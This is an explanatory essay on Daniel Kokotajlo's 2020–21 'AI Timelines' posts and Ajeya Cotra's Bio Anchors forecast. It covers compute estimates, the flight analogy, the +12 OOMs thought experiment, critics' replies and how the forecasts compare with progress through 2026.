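# Daniel Kokotajlo's "AI Timelines" sequence

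## The sequence and the forecast it argues with

"AI Timelines" is a set of posts that the philosopher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2020 and 2021. He collected them on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed AI risk, and on its sister site, the Alignment Forum. AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach some stated level of ability or effect. The most detailed forecast at the time was a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy. Kokotajlo argues that AI able to transform the world could arrive sooner than her report suggested. The report is usually called Bio Anchors because Cotra estimates how much computation powerful AI needs by comparison with brains and evolution.

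The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a London research group that works to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale, commissioned Kokotajlo's investigation of timelines. It took Kokotajlo on as full-time research staff in 2020, as Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* records, and it counted the posts among its publications for that year and the next. Five posts make up the core of the sequence:

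- *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (1 March 2021). Kokotajlo imagines a world with a trillion times more computing power and asks whether transformative AI would follow.
- *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (18 January 2021). The brain's complexity, Kokotajlo argues, is weak evidence that advanced AI is far off.
- *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (29 December 2020). Economic growth is a poor yardstick for AI progress, on Kokotajlo's account, because the decisive events could come before growth picks up.
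- *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (October 2020). Planners should care about the moment when they can no longer change the outcome, which may come years before any visible takeover.
- *How Roodman's GWP model translates to TAI timelines* (16 November 2020). Kokotajlo reads a date of about 2037 off the economist David Roodman's extrapolation of gross world product (GWP), the total output of the world economy, and warns readers not to lean on it.

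In a four-sentence introduction to *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo says the posts run from most to least important and recommends that anyone reading them all go in reverse, the order in which they were written. The publication dates match that order only roughly, since the takeover post directly follows the GDP post in the sequence but the Roodman post came out between them. Kokotajlo had planned a hub post to tie everything together but decided against it, so the overall case doesn't appear in one place in the sequence. In a later comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kokotajlo, writing as kokotajlod, called the sequence "posts making narrower points" and referred readers who wanted the whole argument to a short document from 2021, *The Master Argument for <10-year Timelines*.

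Kokotajlo's interest in dates was practical. In the takeover post, Kokotajlo notes that timelines often come up when people plan careers, and that a plan that takes a long time to produce results is a bad one if they arrive too late to matter. On 5 November 2020, Kokotajlo asked LessWrong readers a related question, whether a person has more influence over the outcome if timelines are short or if they are long. Kokotajlo's own timelines had been getting shorter, and so had those of many colleagues.

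### Counting computation

Both authors measure the difficulty of building an AI in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it.

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, gives a sense of scale. It has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and it learned from about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so the total is

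6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

Kokotajlo usually rounds this to 10^23 FLOP. Most other AI projects of the time used about 10^20. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so GPT-3 was about three OOMs above most other projects. The "+12 OOMs" in Kokotajlo's title means a trillion times more compute.

Kokotajlo and Cotra both want to predict when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive. They define it as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Cotra also gives an economic definition, software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it wherever it was profitable. Annual growth would rise from around 3 percent to about 30 percent, and the economy would double in under three years. Kokotajlo uses the first definition and objects to the second.

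### How much compute would TAI take?

Cotra wrote most of the report between May 2019 and July 2020, so GPT-3 appeared just as she was finishing. She posted it in September 2020 as *Draft report on AI timelines*. She warned that the particular numbers were "very much in flux" and asked readers not to circulate the key graphs on social media, since the conclusions did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

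Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimates when the computation for TAI will become affordable. She first asks how many FLOP developers would need to train a transformative model with only the knowledge of 2020. She expresses her answer as a probability distribution over many orders of magnitude. Most of the report goes into building this distribution from six hypotheses, each of which ties the requirement to some quantity in biology.

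The lifetime anchor is the easiest to calculate. A person learns to do everything an adult can do in about 32 years, so perhaps an AI could learn as much from the same amount of computation. Cotra's central estimate is that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second, which comes to 10^24 FLOP over 32 years (about 10^9 seconds). That is only about three times the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and it would have cost around ten million dollars at 2020 prices. Cotra gave this anchor little weight. If it were right, and 2020's methods learned as well as the brain does, several companies could already have easily afforded to train TAI.

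The evolution anchor, at the other extreme, sets the requirement equal to all the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. Because most animals are tiny, Cotra's estimate assumes that the average one has a brain about the size of a nematode worm's. About 10^21 of these animals, each performing 10^4 FLOP per second for roughly 10^16 seconds, would perform 10^41 FLOP in total. Developers would need this much only if they had to find intelligence by a search as blind as natural selection.

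Cotra puts most of her probability on three neural network anchors, which fall in the seventeen orders of magnitude between these two. For these anchors, she assumes that TAI is a network that does about ten times as much computation per second as a brain, because engineers usually build less efficiently than nature. That gives 10^16 FLOP for each second of the model's experience. Scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a network's size and the data it needs, suggest that a network this large needs roughly 10^15 training examples. The estimate also depends heavily on the length of each example.

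Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a walk-through of Cotra's report, defines her term "horizon length" as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. A next-word prediction can be checked almost immediately, but a model learning to run a company might act for months before anyone could tell how well it was doing. If one example lasts one second, training takes about 10^31 FLOP, and each thousandfold increase in the horizon adds three OOMs. Cotra considers short horizons (centred on about half a minute), medium ones (about nine hours) and long ones (about a year).

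The last hypothesis, the genome anchor, treats the human genome as what training must find. A genome holds fewer than a billion bytes, far fewer than the number of parameters in a brain-sized network, so the search needs far fewer examples. But the French AI safety centre CeSIA explains in its textbook that signals about a genome's fitness are sparse, so the anchor makes sense only with long horizons, meaning that each example is long. The anchor also assumes that engineers can search much more efficiently than evolution did.

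The table multiplies out rounded central values for each hypothesis and gives the weight that Cotra put on it.

| Anchor | What sets the training compute | Rough FLOP | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | One brain, from birth to age 32 | 10^24 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-scale network, half a minute per example | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | Genome-sized set of parameters, a year per example | 10^33 to 10^34 | 10% |
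| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-scale network, nine hours per example | 10^35 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-scale network, a year per example | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The weights add up to 90 percent. Cotra reserved the other 10 percent for the possibility that all six hypotheses fall well short of the true requirement. The three hypotheses with the lowest compute requirements have a combined weight of 35 percent, and half of the medium-horizon weight brings the total to 50, so the median of her distribution is near 10^35 FLOP. It falls there largely because Cotra thought nine-hour examples were a better guess than half-minute ones, which is a judgment about what sort of training TAI needs and is based very little on biology.

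### From compute to dates

Cotra uses three trends to convert a requirement in FLOP into a year. She assumes that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, slower than the historical average of about 1.5 years, because progress in chips has been slowing. Better algorithms reduce the requirement by about one order of magnitude per decade. Developers also become willing to spend more on a single training run, though she expected budgets to take decades to reach a trillion dollars.

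The median requirement is 10^35 FLOP. In 2020 a dollar bought very roughly 10^17 FLOP, so the run would have cost 10^18 dollars, about ten thousand times the world's yearly output. In the forecast, the price of computation halves twelve times by 2050, so a dollar buys about 4,000 times as much, and better algorithms reduce the requirement to 10^32 FLOP. The run would then cost about $250 billion, which is enormous but within the range Cotra expected someone to pay by that date.

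Cotra's model, a program in Python, repeats this calculation for every year. It works out the largest training run anyone would pay for, then finds what share of the distribution lies at or below that size. That share is the probability that TAI has become affordable, and Cotra uses it as an estimate of the probability that TAI has arrived. The forecast is sensitive to the distribution. Hardware and algorithms together gain about one OOM every four or five years, so an error of three OOMs in the requirement, the difference between medium and short horizons, can shift the date by more than a decade.

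In a review beneath Cotra's post, Kokotajlo called her report "the best thing that's ever been written about AI timelines". He compared it to a climate model, and other forecasters' work to extending a temperature graph. He thought it was a mistake to average Cotra's answer with answers from cruder methods, and that people should instead put their own beliefs into her model. For instance, someone who thinks data is the real bottleneck can move the distribution towards much higher requirements and replace the trend in algorithms with one for data collection.

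Kokotajlo suggested that the model assumes almost nothing, which seems too generous. Someone who thinks TAI requires an idea nobody has had yet must still express this as a number of FLOP, and it is hard to know what number to choose. Still, the model's flexibility explains the form of the disagreement. Kokotajlo found that many of his other objections to the report barely changed the final answer, but the distribution over training compute changed it a lot, and he thought Cotra had placed that distribution substantially too high.

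Other readers also started from the report. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a summary for lay readers, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky called it the forecast he found most informative. The report's headline estimates were a median training requirement of roughly 10^35 FLOP and a median date shortly after 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra rounded that date to 2050 and recalled that the model had also given a probability of about 15 percent for TAI by 2036. She added that both figures had been close to her all-things-considered view at the time.

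## Does the brain's complexity show that advanced AI is far off?

The brain is intricate, nobody fully understands it, and it learns from far less data than a neural network does. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Kokotajlo argues that these facts are almost no evidence that TAI will be hard to build. He thinks evolution produces complicated and efficient things by default, even where a simple and wasteful design would work nearly as well for human purposes. His argument matters for Cotra's forecast, which depends heavily on how much training compute TAI needs, because these facts seem to be a reason to estimate a high figure.

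Kokotajlo uses the term "special sauce" for the design insights that TAI needs beyond size and training time. He thinks the amount required is the biggest source of uncertainty about timelines, and that it is very similar to Cotra's compute requirement, which is the computation needed to train TAI with only the knowledge of 2020. Developers who lack an insight have to make up for it with computation, so the more special sauce TAI needs, the higher Cotra's requirement is.

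### Flight in the 1800s

Kokotajlo presents the dispute as a conversation between Shorty, who expects transformative AI soon, and Longs, who doesn't. He pairs it with a nearly identical conversation about flying machines, set in the late 1800s.

| Speaker | On AI | On flight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shorty | Brains are giant neural networks, so giant neural networks could reach human level. | Birds are winged creatures that paddle through the air, so winged machines could do the same. |
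| Longs | Brains probably don't learn by backpropagation, the usual way of adjusting a network's parameters, and their chemistry may matter too. | Birds flap, while machines have propellers and fixed wings, and the flow of air between feathers may matter too. |
| Shorty | The key variables are size and training time. Once they match a human's, the details should take a few years. | The key variables are engine power and weight. Once engines match bird muscle, the details should take a few years. |
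| Longs | Brains learn from less data, and nobody knows why. | Birds soar without flapping and steer without crashing, and nobody knows how. |

Longs adds that evolution took billions of generations to produce humans, and birds as well, so engineers may have to search just as laboriously.

Shorty's threshold for AI is the HBHL ("human brain, human lifetime") milestone, when developers can train a network the size of a human brain for as long as a human lifetime. Kokotajlo deliberately leaves "size" and "training time" vague, but how they are defined greatly affects how far away the milestone is. Measured in FLOP, Cotra's lifetime anchor puts it at only about three times the training compute of GPT-3, which developers have since far exceeded. Yet Shorty describes the largest network of the day as a thousandth the size of a brain.

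The threshold for flight is easier to measure. Kokotajlo guessed, before he had any data, that engines' low power-to-weight ratio had held flight back. Halfway through his first draft, he looked up the Wright Flyer's motor and found that its ratio was close to that of bird muscle. He then hired a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect and plot figures for engines, mainly from before 1910. The ratio rose over time, and powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle.

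The data are rough. Nanjajjar couldn't find the power or weight of many engines, and most of the steam figures use the weight of a whole locomotive, which makes the engines look worse than they were. The figure for bird muscle comes from one species. Kokotajlo doubts this matters much, because the two best steam engines need no correction and the graph would look about the same if bird muscle were twice or half as powerful.

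A friend had told Kokotajlo that the Wright brothers won because they studied birds and experimented tirelessly, for instance in wind tunnels. Kokotajlo concludes from the graph that insight determined who invented flight but not the decade in which it was invented. The graph alone can't establish this, because good engines and the Wrights' understanding of control arrived at about the same time, and either could have been the last thing needed.

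Kokotajlo's argument therefore also depends on the claim that better engines would soon have made the Wrights' insights unnecessary. He argues that engines a hundred times as powerful for their weight would have let people fly with very crude designs. Extra power would make a working design easier to find, though some designs, such as Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine, would still fail. The same should hold for neural networks. If a brain-sized network trained for the equivalent of a human lifetime proves too hard to get right, developers can try again with ten times the parameters and ten times the training.

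His example of a crude design was a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip and a low centre of gravity to keep it steady. A reader pointed out that a low centre of gravity doesn't stabilise a helicopter. Kokotajlo retracted the example and later called it his main regret about the post, because it contradicted his point, which he still thought was right. The mistake matters because stability is one of the problems Longs worries about, and extra power didn't solve it here.

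Readers also questioned whether flight was a fair comparison. One proposed nuclear fusion instead. Stars prove that fusion works, and someone reasoning like Shorty could say that the key variables are temperature and pressure, and that stronger magnets would deal with any trouble controlling the plasma. Yet decades of work along those lines had not produced a power station. Another reader noted that flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, but human-level intelligence evolved only once, which suggests that intelligence is harder to find.

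Kokotajlo's account of evolution partly answers the point about repeated evolution. Large brains use a lot of energy, so they may be rare partly because their benefits seldom outweigh that drawback. He has a weaker answer to the example of fusion, but he never claims that one favourable case settles much. He calls flight weak evidence that TAI will come soon after the HBHL milestone, and says he would like to see a proper survey of cases where people tried to build something that nature had already produced. If flight turned out to be typical, he would count that as strong evidence for short timelines, but one success (flight) and one failure (fusion) are too few to show that it is.

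### What evolution would do anyway

Kokotajlo's argument about complexity doesn't depend on flight being typical. He imagines a world where TAI needs only a fairly simple network, ten times the size of a human brain and trained for ten times as long, and gives five reasons why human brains would look no different in that world.

1. Evolved creatures are usually hard to understand, even when a simple design would do. People still misunderstood basic things about how birds fly when the Wright brothers began, and there is still no complete theory of flapping flight.
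2. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy, slow its owner down and make birth even more difficult. Clever modules and instincts that save space are a better bargain.
3. Animals can't easily get ten times the experience either, because a longer childhood gives them more time to be eaten or have an accident. It is safer to build some behaviour in from birth.
4. Evolution gets its optimisations almost for free. It is already running through millions of individuals over millions of generations, so a huge search over brain designs costs it little extra.
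5. A blank-slate brain might be very capable and still fail to reproduce. Much of the brain's built-in structure may be there to point its abilities at evolution's goals.

People should therefore expect the brain to be complicated whether TAI is easy or hard to build, so its complexity is little evidence either way. Longs can still argue from a particular property of the brain, X, but must first show that TAI needs X. Aeroplanes, for example, turned out not to need flapping wings. Longs must also show that developers are unlikely to work X out soon after they have enough size and training time. Kokotajlo thinks this second condition is hard to meet, because developers can search more efficiently than evolution did, borrow ideas from biology, and keep increasing size and training time to make the problem easier.

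### Data-efficiency

Kokotajlo applies the test to learning from few examples, the property he thinks gives Longs the best chance. In the weak version of the argument, people need far fewer examples than AI does, and this matters a great deal to people, so TAI must be far off. This reasoning fails because aeroplanes work fine, even though a bird that wasted energy as they do would soon die.

Kokotajlo borrows the strong version from Cotra. AI could learn call-centre work or truck driving from plentiful data, but doing those jobs wouldn't transform the world. TAI would have to do things like run companies, lead armies and design chips. A slow learner would make many expensive mistakes while gathering experience, and the world might have changed by the time it was ready.

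The other half of the strong version is the claim that efficient learning won't come soon. Researchers have tried to achieve it for decades. Larger networks do learn from less data, but if the trend continues, they will still need more data than people do after growing by a few more orders of magnitude. Searching for a better learning method could take an enormous amount of computation, as it did for evolution. There is also no reason to think that only a brain-sized network can learn efficiently, so if researchers haven't found the right method in decades of work on small networks, they probably won't find it in one more decade with large ones.

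Kokotajlo thought this was a good argument but didn't accept it. He had made up supporting claims that would persuade him if true, but he hadn't checked them and suspected that some were false. He also imagined someone in 1895 making an equally plausible case about energy efficiency or flight control. Aeroplanes didn't need the efficiency, and control wasn't difficult enough to delay them for long.

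Some readers disputed the claim that efficient learning was decades away. One held that other families of learning algorithm, especially those built on explicit probabilities, already learned as efficiently as people. Another thought that EfficientZero, a game-playing program, had disproved the claim soon after Kokotajlo wrote, using fairly simple changes to existing methods. But a program's success at games is weak evidence about whether it could run a company.

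Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a look back at Cotra's forecast, reports that by 2026 AI had gone from doing tasks that take people seconds to doing tasks that take hours. That is progress towards the kind of work the strong argument is about, but it doesn't show that AI learns as efficiently as people do, because a model can finish a long task using what it learned in training and learn very little from the task itself.

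Slow learning also matters more in some jobs than in others. A computer can check a mathematical proof, so mistakes do little harm and a slow learner can try again. Nobody can check a plan for running a company this way. The strong argument is therefore most plausible for jobs where feedback is slow and mistakes do serious harm.

### Can brains date AI at all?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised Kokotajlo's post for the Alignment Newsletter, thought that it didn't undermine Bio Anchors. Cotra estimates what a brain-scale network would cost to train and asks when someone could pay for it. She doesn't cite the brain's mysteriousness as a reason to think TAI is far off.

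Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the 1990s, attacks that step in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argues that the date of artificial general intelligence (AGI) depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first, and he thinks they can't get a date from it without the other two.

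Yudkowsky argues that the brain's computation is a poor guide to when AGI will arrive, because an AI will use computation very differently. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. That inference sounds silly because people know how differently brains and chips use energy. They know much less about how brains and future AIs use computation, but in his view that ignorance doesn't make the two any more alike.

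He also objects to Cotra treating new knowledge as a steady fall in the computation needed. He calculates that, at her rate, someone with only the methods of 2006 could have built a professional-level Go program using 8 to 16 times as much computing power as AlphaGo, which DeepMind built about a decade later. He finds this absurd, because researchers in 2006 were only just learning to train networks more than a few layers deep. New methods can make things possible that no feasible amount of computation would have achieved before.

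Yudkowsky argued that Cotra's figure could serve as a rough upper limit only if the method it assumes would work, and he doubted that it would. He suspected that a GPT model scaled up to her estimate of human size would level off not far beyond GPT-3.

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky (2021) answered that most of this criticism targeted assumptions Cotra explicitly doesn't make about how developers will build TAI. He reads her estimates as a way to bound timelines, which is more modest than picking a year. The researcher Carl Shulman defended the attention to hardware in a comment on Yudkowsky's dialogue. He argued that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the amount of human research by only a few, so computing power probably explained more of the progress.

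Evidence from chess in the same discussion supports both sides. In Shulman's favour, modern software could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget, and modern hardware could have done it for less than a thousandth. But the old programs couldn't realistically have reached the 2015 standard of play on any amount of hardware, which matches Yudkowsky's point about Go.

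Any flying machine needs enough power for its weight, whether it flaps or turns a propeller. That would explain why a quantity measured in birds lined up with the invention of flight in the engine data, an apparent counterexample to Yudkowsky. Nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence, and Kokotajlo acknowledges in an appendix that he hasn't explained why size and training time should be the key variables. He also had the benefit of hindsight, because he picked the right variable before he saw the data but already knew what an aeroplane was. Yudkowsky notes that people were putting flight fifty years away just two years before it happened.

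Yudkowsky's own expectations have a mixed record. Astral Codex Ten found in 2026 that the new paradigm he expected had not appeared and that progress had mostly followed measurable trends in computation. His hunch that Cotra's dates were too late has held up much better. Her largest error was in the growth of knowledge, which he had said nobody could graph. She assumed that algorithms would become about 30 percent more efficient each year, but the later figure was about 200 percent. The error was serious, but a better estimate of the same quantity would have corrected most of it, which counts against Yudkowsky's advice to throw out the whole model.

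Kokotajlo kept Cotra's framework because he thought people needed a probability distribution over dates to make decisions such as whether to go to graduate school. He replaced her six anchors with his own distribution, which drew only partly on biology.

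## Would a trillion times more computing power have been enough?

Kokotajlo's own distribution rests on a thought experiment. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, a "Compute Fairy" visits Earth in 2016 and makes every computer a trillion times faster, with memory and bandwidth to match. Researchers otherwise carry on as they did. OpenAI, which in reality trained GPT-3 with 10^23 FLOP, trains something with 10^35 instead, and projects that used 10^20 use 10^32. Kokotajlo asks what people could build in this world, and how likely they would be to have TAI by the end of 2020.

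The second question is how likely it is that 10^35 FLOP or less would be enough to train TAI with the knowledge of 2020. The answer can be used directly in Cotra's model, and hers is about 50 percent, because 10^35 is roughly her median. Kokotajlo estimated that median by holding a ruler to her graph. He thought most disagreements about timelines were about whether developers could get TAI just by adding compute. With unlimited compute they surely could, since they could search through every possible network, so people must be disagreeing about whether some particular amount is enough. If everyone in a discussion thinks 10^35 is plainly enough, he suggests arguing about 10^29 instead, or about 10^41 if everyone thinks 10^35 is far too little.

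### Five ways to spend 10^35 FLOP

Kokotajlo sketched five projects to help readers picture the answer.

- OmegaStar is a brain-sized version of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, which had about a tenth as many parameters as a honeybee has synapses. It learns all 30,000 games in the Steam store for 10^34 FLOP, and spends some of the rest predicting text, images and video.
- Amp(GPT-7) starts with a language model of 10^17 parameters, trained on 10^17 pieces of text, audio and video. Copies of the model call one another in a "bureaucracy" that splits up tasks and combines the results. An evolutionary search then breeds better bureaucracies, for about 10^35 FLOP in total.
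- Crystal Nights evolves intelligent creatures in a virtual world. Cotra's evolution anchor is 10^41 FLOP, so the designers must be a million times more efficient than natural selection. They could start with large-brained land animals, make big brains cheap to run, and breed directly for intelligence.
- Skunkworks spends a million times more compute on engineers' simulations, which makes them much more detailed, and uses them to test 1,000 variations of each design over 1,000 generations.
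- Neuromorph simulates a brain from a rough scan and fills in the missing details at random. A simulated year costs at most 10^25 FLOP, so the budget covers 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains.

Kokotajlo thought all five were likely to produce something transformative within five years. He put the probability of TAI at 90 percent and said it would be 99 percent if he trusted only his own reasoning.

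Amp(GPT-7) doesn't fit the budget as he described it. Kokotajlo multiplied 50,000 bureaucracies by 50,000 generations, 10^8 calls, 10^17 parameters and six FLOP per parameter, and got 1.5 × 10^35. A commenter found two mistakes. Running a network takes only two FLOP per parameter per token, because the other four go on adjusting the parameters during training. Kokotajlo had also allowed one token per call, and a call that checks a fact or breaks up a question needs far more. At 1,000 tokens per call, the search costs

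50,000 × 50,000 × 10^8 × 10^17 × 2 × 1,000 = 5 × 10^37 FLOP,

or 500 times the whole budget. A search with about 2,200 bureaucracies and 2,200 generations would cost 10^35, before counting the training of GPT-7 itself. Whether that would be enough is anyone's guess, but so is whether 50,000 would be.

A long review on LessWrong makes this complaint about all the projects. The reviewer liked the question, because fixing an amount of compute and asking what could be done with it can reveal that a forecaster has imagined a wasteful way to build something, but objected that Kokotajlo mostly lists inputs and leaves readers to supply the outcomes. For Skunkworks, for instance, he says little more than that extra compute would presumably help with engineering simulations. The reviewer also noticed that Amp's search was meant to use about as much compute as training its model. Someone could therefore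 have run a smaller search, of about 1,600 generations, with the compute used to train GPT-3, which raises the question of why 50,000 generations would achieve something that 1,600 wouldn't.

Kokotajlo did use the scaling laws to predict that GPT-7's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, would be about a quarter of GPT-3's, and he expected GPT-7 to be superhuman at the tasks researchers had used to test GPT-3. But predicting text very well is not the same as transforming the world. He agreed with the reviewer that he could have argued more, but the post was already long, he had hoped readers would attack particular designs, and he was uneasy about publishing recipes for AGI. That unease was also one reason he chose 12 OOMs, since he thought he could have made much the same point with six. These are fair reasons, but without the argument, the 90 percent rests heavily on his intuition.

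### A three-dollar worm

Rohin Shah found a way to test one of the projects cheaply. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Using Neuromorph's figure of 1.2 million FLOP per second for each neuron, he worked out the cost of simulating 100 generations of 100 worms for a day each:

302 × 86,400 × (1.2 × 10^6) × 100 × 100 ≈ 3 × 10^17 FLOP.

That was about three dollars' worth of computation. Shah asked why nobody had managed it with a worm if the method had a good chance of working on a human brain.

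Kokotajlo answered that Neuromorph was the least promising of the five, though he still gave it more than a 50 percent chance. It only had to produce something useful, which is easier than copying a particular animal. He also suspected that worms were harder to simulate per neuron, because their genes can give each of their 302 neurons its own instructions, while human genes can't do that for billions of neurons. Shah replied that even a hundredfold difference would put the cost at only $300. He expected the project to fail because of details nobody had specified, such as how to connect the neurons or feed signals into them, and searching every possibility would soon use up the budget.

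Neither Kokotajlo nor Shah had read much of the research on simulating worms, and they didn't pursue the question further. A 2005 attempt had used a genetic algorithm and got some wormlike behaviour, which might be all Kokotajlo needed. Shah's objection still seriously weakens the case for Neuromorph, because there had been enough computing power for the worm version for years and it had produced so little. It weakens the case for OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7) less, because they enlarge systems that already worked.

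After conversations with people who gave lower answers, Kokotajlo reduced his own from 90 to 80 percent. He divided the remaining 20 points roughly as follows:

- Five points for the scaling laws breaking down. He thought this had perhaps a 20 percent chance of happening soon, but some of the projects didn't depend on those laws.
- Ten points for long horizons being unavoidable, so that 10^35 FLOP would buy impressive chatbots and nothing transformative. He doubted this because the rule would have to apply to simulated evolution as well as to ordinary training.
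- Five points for things nobody had thought of.

### From 80 percent to a date

Kokotajlo then calculated how a different answer would change Cotra's forecast. She puts 50 percent of the probability below 10^35. Raising this to 80 percent without changing the shape of that part of the curve means multiplying every probability below 10^35 by 1.6. The new median is the point that used to have 50 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 31 percent of the probability below it, and Cotra's model reaches that point shortly after 2040.

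| Probability that 10^35 FLOP is enough | Old percentile that becomes the median | Median date for TAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50th | Shortly after 2050 |
| 65% | 38th | Mid-2040s |
| 80% | 31st | Shortly after 2040 |
| 90% | 28th | About 2040 |

The dates for 65 and 90 percent are interpolations between Cotra's figures and Kokotajlo's reading of her spreadsheet. Going from 80 to 90 percent makes very little difference, so his retreat hardly affected his conclusion. He thought the true dates would be earlier, because this method leaves a sharp drop at 10^35, and a believable curve would start falling before that.

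Other readers objected to moving the probability in proportion. All five projects need something like 12 extra OOMs, so these readers saw no reason for them to make anyone more confident that six would be enough. One commenter illustrated the problem with two fair coins. You score 1 if the first coin is heads, 2 if it is tails and the second is heads, and 3 if both are tails. The chances are 50, 25 and 25 percent. If you then learn that the second coin is heads, a score of 3 is impossible, and sharing out its 25 percent in proportion would give 67 percent for a score of 1 and 33 percent for a score of 2. The right answer is 50 percent each, because the coins are independent.

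The same thing could happen with compute. If all 30 points landed just below 10^35, Cotra's median wouldn't move. Kokotajlo replied that such a curve would need an implausible spike, with 11 OOMs far more likely than 13. He drew a curve as unfavourable to short timelines as he could while keeping 80 percent within 12 OOMs, and it still had 20 percent within six. That is a good reply to the extreme case, but the coins still show that the ten-year shift depends on an extra assumption about the shape of the curve.

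### How far the world has come

The researcher Abram Demski asked how quickly anyone would cover these orders of magnitude. For a while, the largest training runs had grown fast enough to cover 12 OOMs in about 12 years, but that growth had stalled. On the older trend, which Demski put at one OOM every six or seven years, 12 OOMs would take about 75 years. Kokotajlo answered that speed was separate from the distribution, and that falling prices and rising budgets would both help. He felt "quite confident" that if six more OOMs were enough with 2020's ideas, TAI would come by 2030, and he thought the same was probably true of eight.

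Growth since then has been much closer to Demski's fast case. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is more than three OOMs above GPT-3, an increase that took five years and would have taken about twenty on Demski's slower trend.

But the most capable models no longer always use the most training compute. In December 2026, *backslashN's Shortform* cited Anthropic's statement that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including the training after the main run. A reply pointed out that this leaves room for exceptions, perhaps including the Mythos and Fable models. Epoch AI had put Claude Opus 4, from 2025, at 1.5 × 10^26, a figure it labels speculative. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* partly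 explains the change by noting that companies were spending much of their compute on experiments to find better training methods, and that Grok 4 wasn't markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4 despite its record amount of training data.

These better methods count towards Kokotajlo's 12 OOMs because they reduce the compute needed for a given result. Epoch AI surveyed published estimates and found that pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns to predict text, becomes several times more efficient each year. The threefold yearly gain that Scott Alexander uses in Astral Codex Ten gives these rough totals.

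| Training run | Actual FLOP | Gain from better algorithms since GPT-3 | Equivalent with 2020's algorithms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | 1 | 3 × 10^23 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 240 | 1 × 10^29 |
| A Claude model trained with 10^26 FLOP (2026) | 1 × 10^26 | 730 | 7 × 10^28 |

So by late 2026 developers had reached the equivalent of roughly 10^29 FLOP, about halfway from 10^23 to 10^35 in OOMs. The figure is nearer 10^28 if algorithms improved only twofold a year, and nearer 10^30 if they improved fivefold. The estimates may also be biased, since the developers with the best algorithms may also do the largest runs. Cotra had warned that progress on narrow, well-measured tasks might overstate progress towards TAI, which nobody can measure directly.

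The six OOMs Kokotajlo expected by 2030 had more or less arrived by the end of 2026, so he was right about the pace, and even a bit cautious. His conditional claim is harder to judge, because only getting TAI would show that six OOMs "are enough". No change on the scale of the industrial revolution has happened yet. When Epoch AI's staff tried six leading models on their own work in November 2026, none met the standard they set for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. This is some evidence that six OOMs were too few, but it isn't conclusive, because companies need time to turn a capable model into products, the economy needs time to respond, and his deadline is still years away.

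Eight OOMs should come well before 2030 if the recent pace continues. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 came from longer training runs, and Epoch AI warns that growth could slow after 2027 if that trend ends.

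### What did Bio Anchors get wrong?

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says Cotra's forecast failed mainly because she underestimated algorithmic progress. By his account, she expected effective compute, which combines actual compute with better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network, halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress than that for TAI. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like AlexNet's, where researchers have already made the simple improvements. In 2025 John Crox put measured growth rates into Tom Davidson's extended version of Bio Anchors and got a forecast of AGI in 2030.

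Alexander's diagnosis is also awkward for Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo had concentrated on the distribution over training compute because changes elsewhere seemed to matter less. Faster progress in chips, for instance, would bring Cotra's median forward only to about 2045. But if effective compute grows by one OOM a year, it reaches 10^35 in about 2032, and someone who accepts Cotra's distribution unchanged gets a median around then. The step from 50 to 80 percent covers two or three OOMs, so at that rate it moves the date by two or three years instead of ten.

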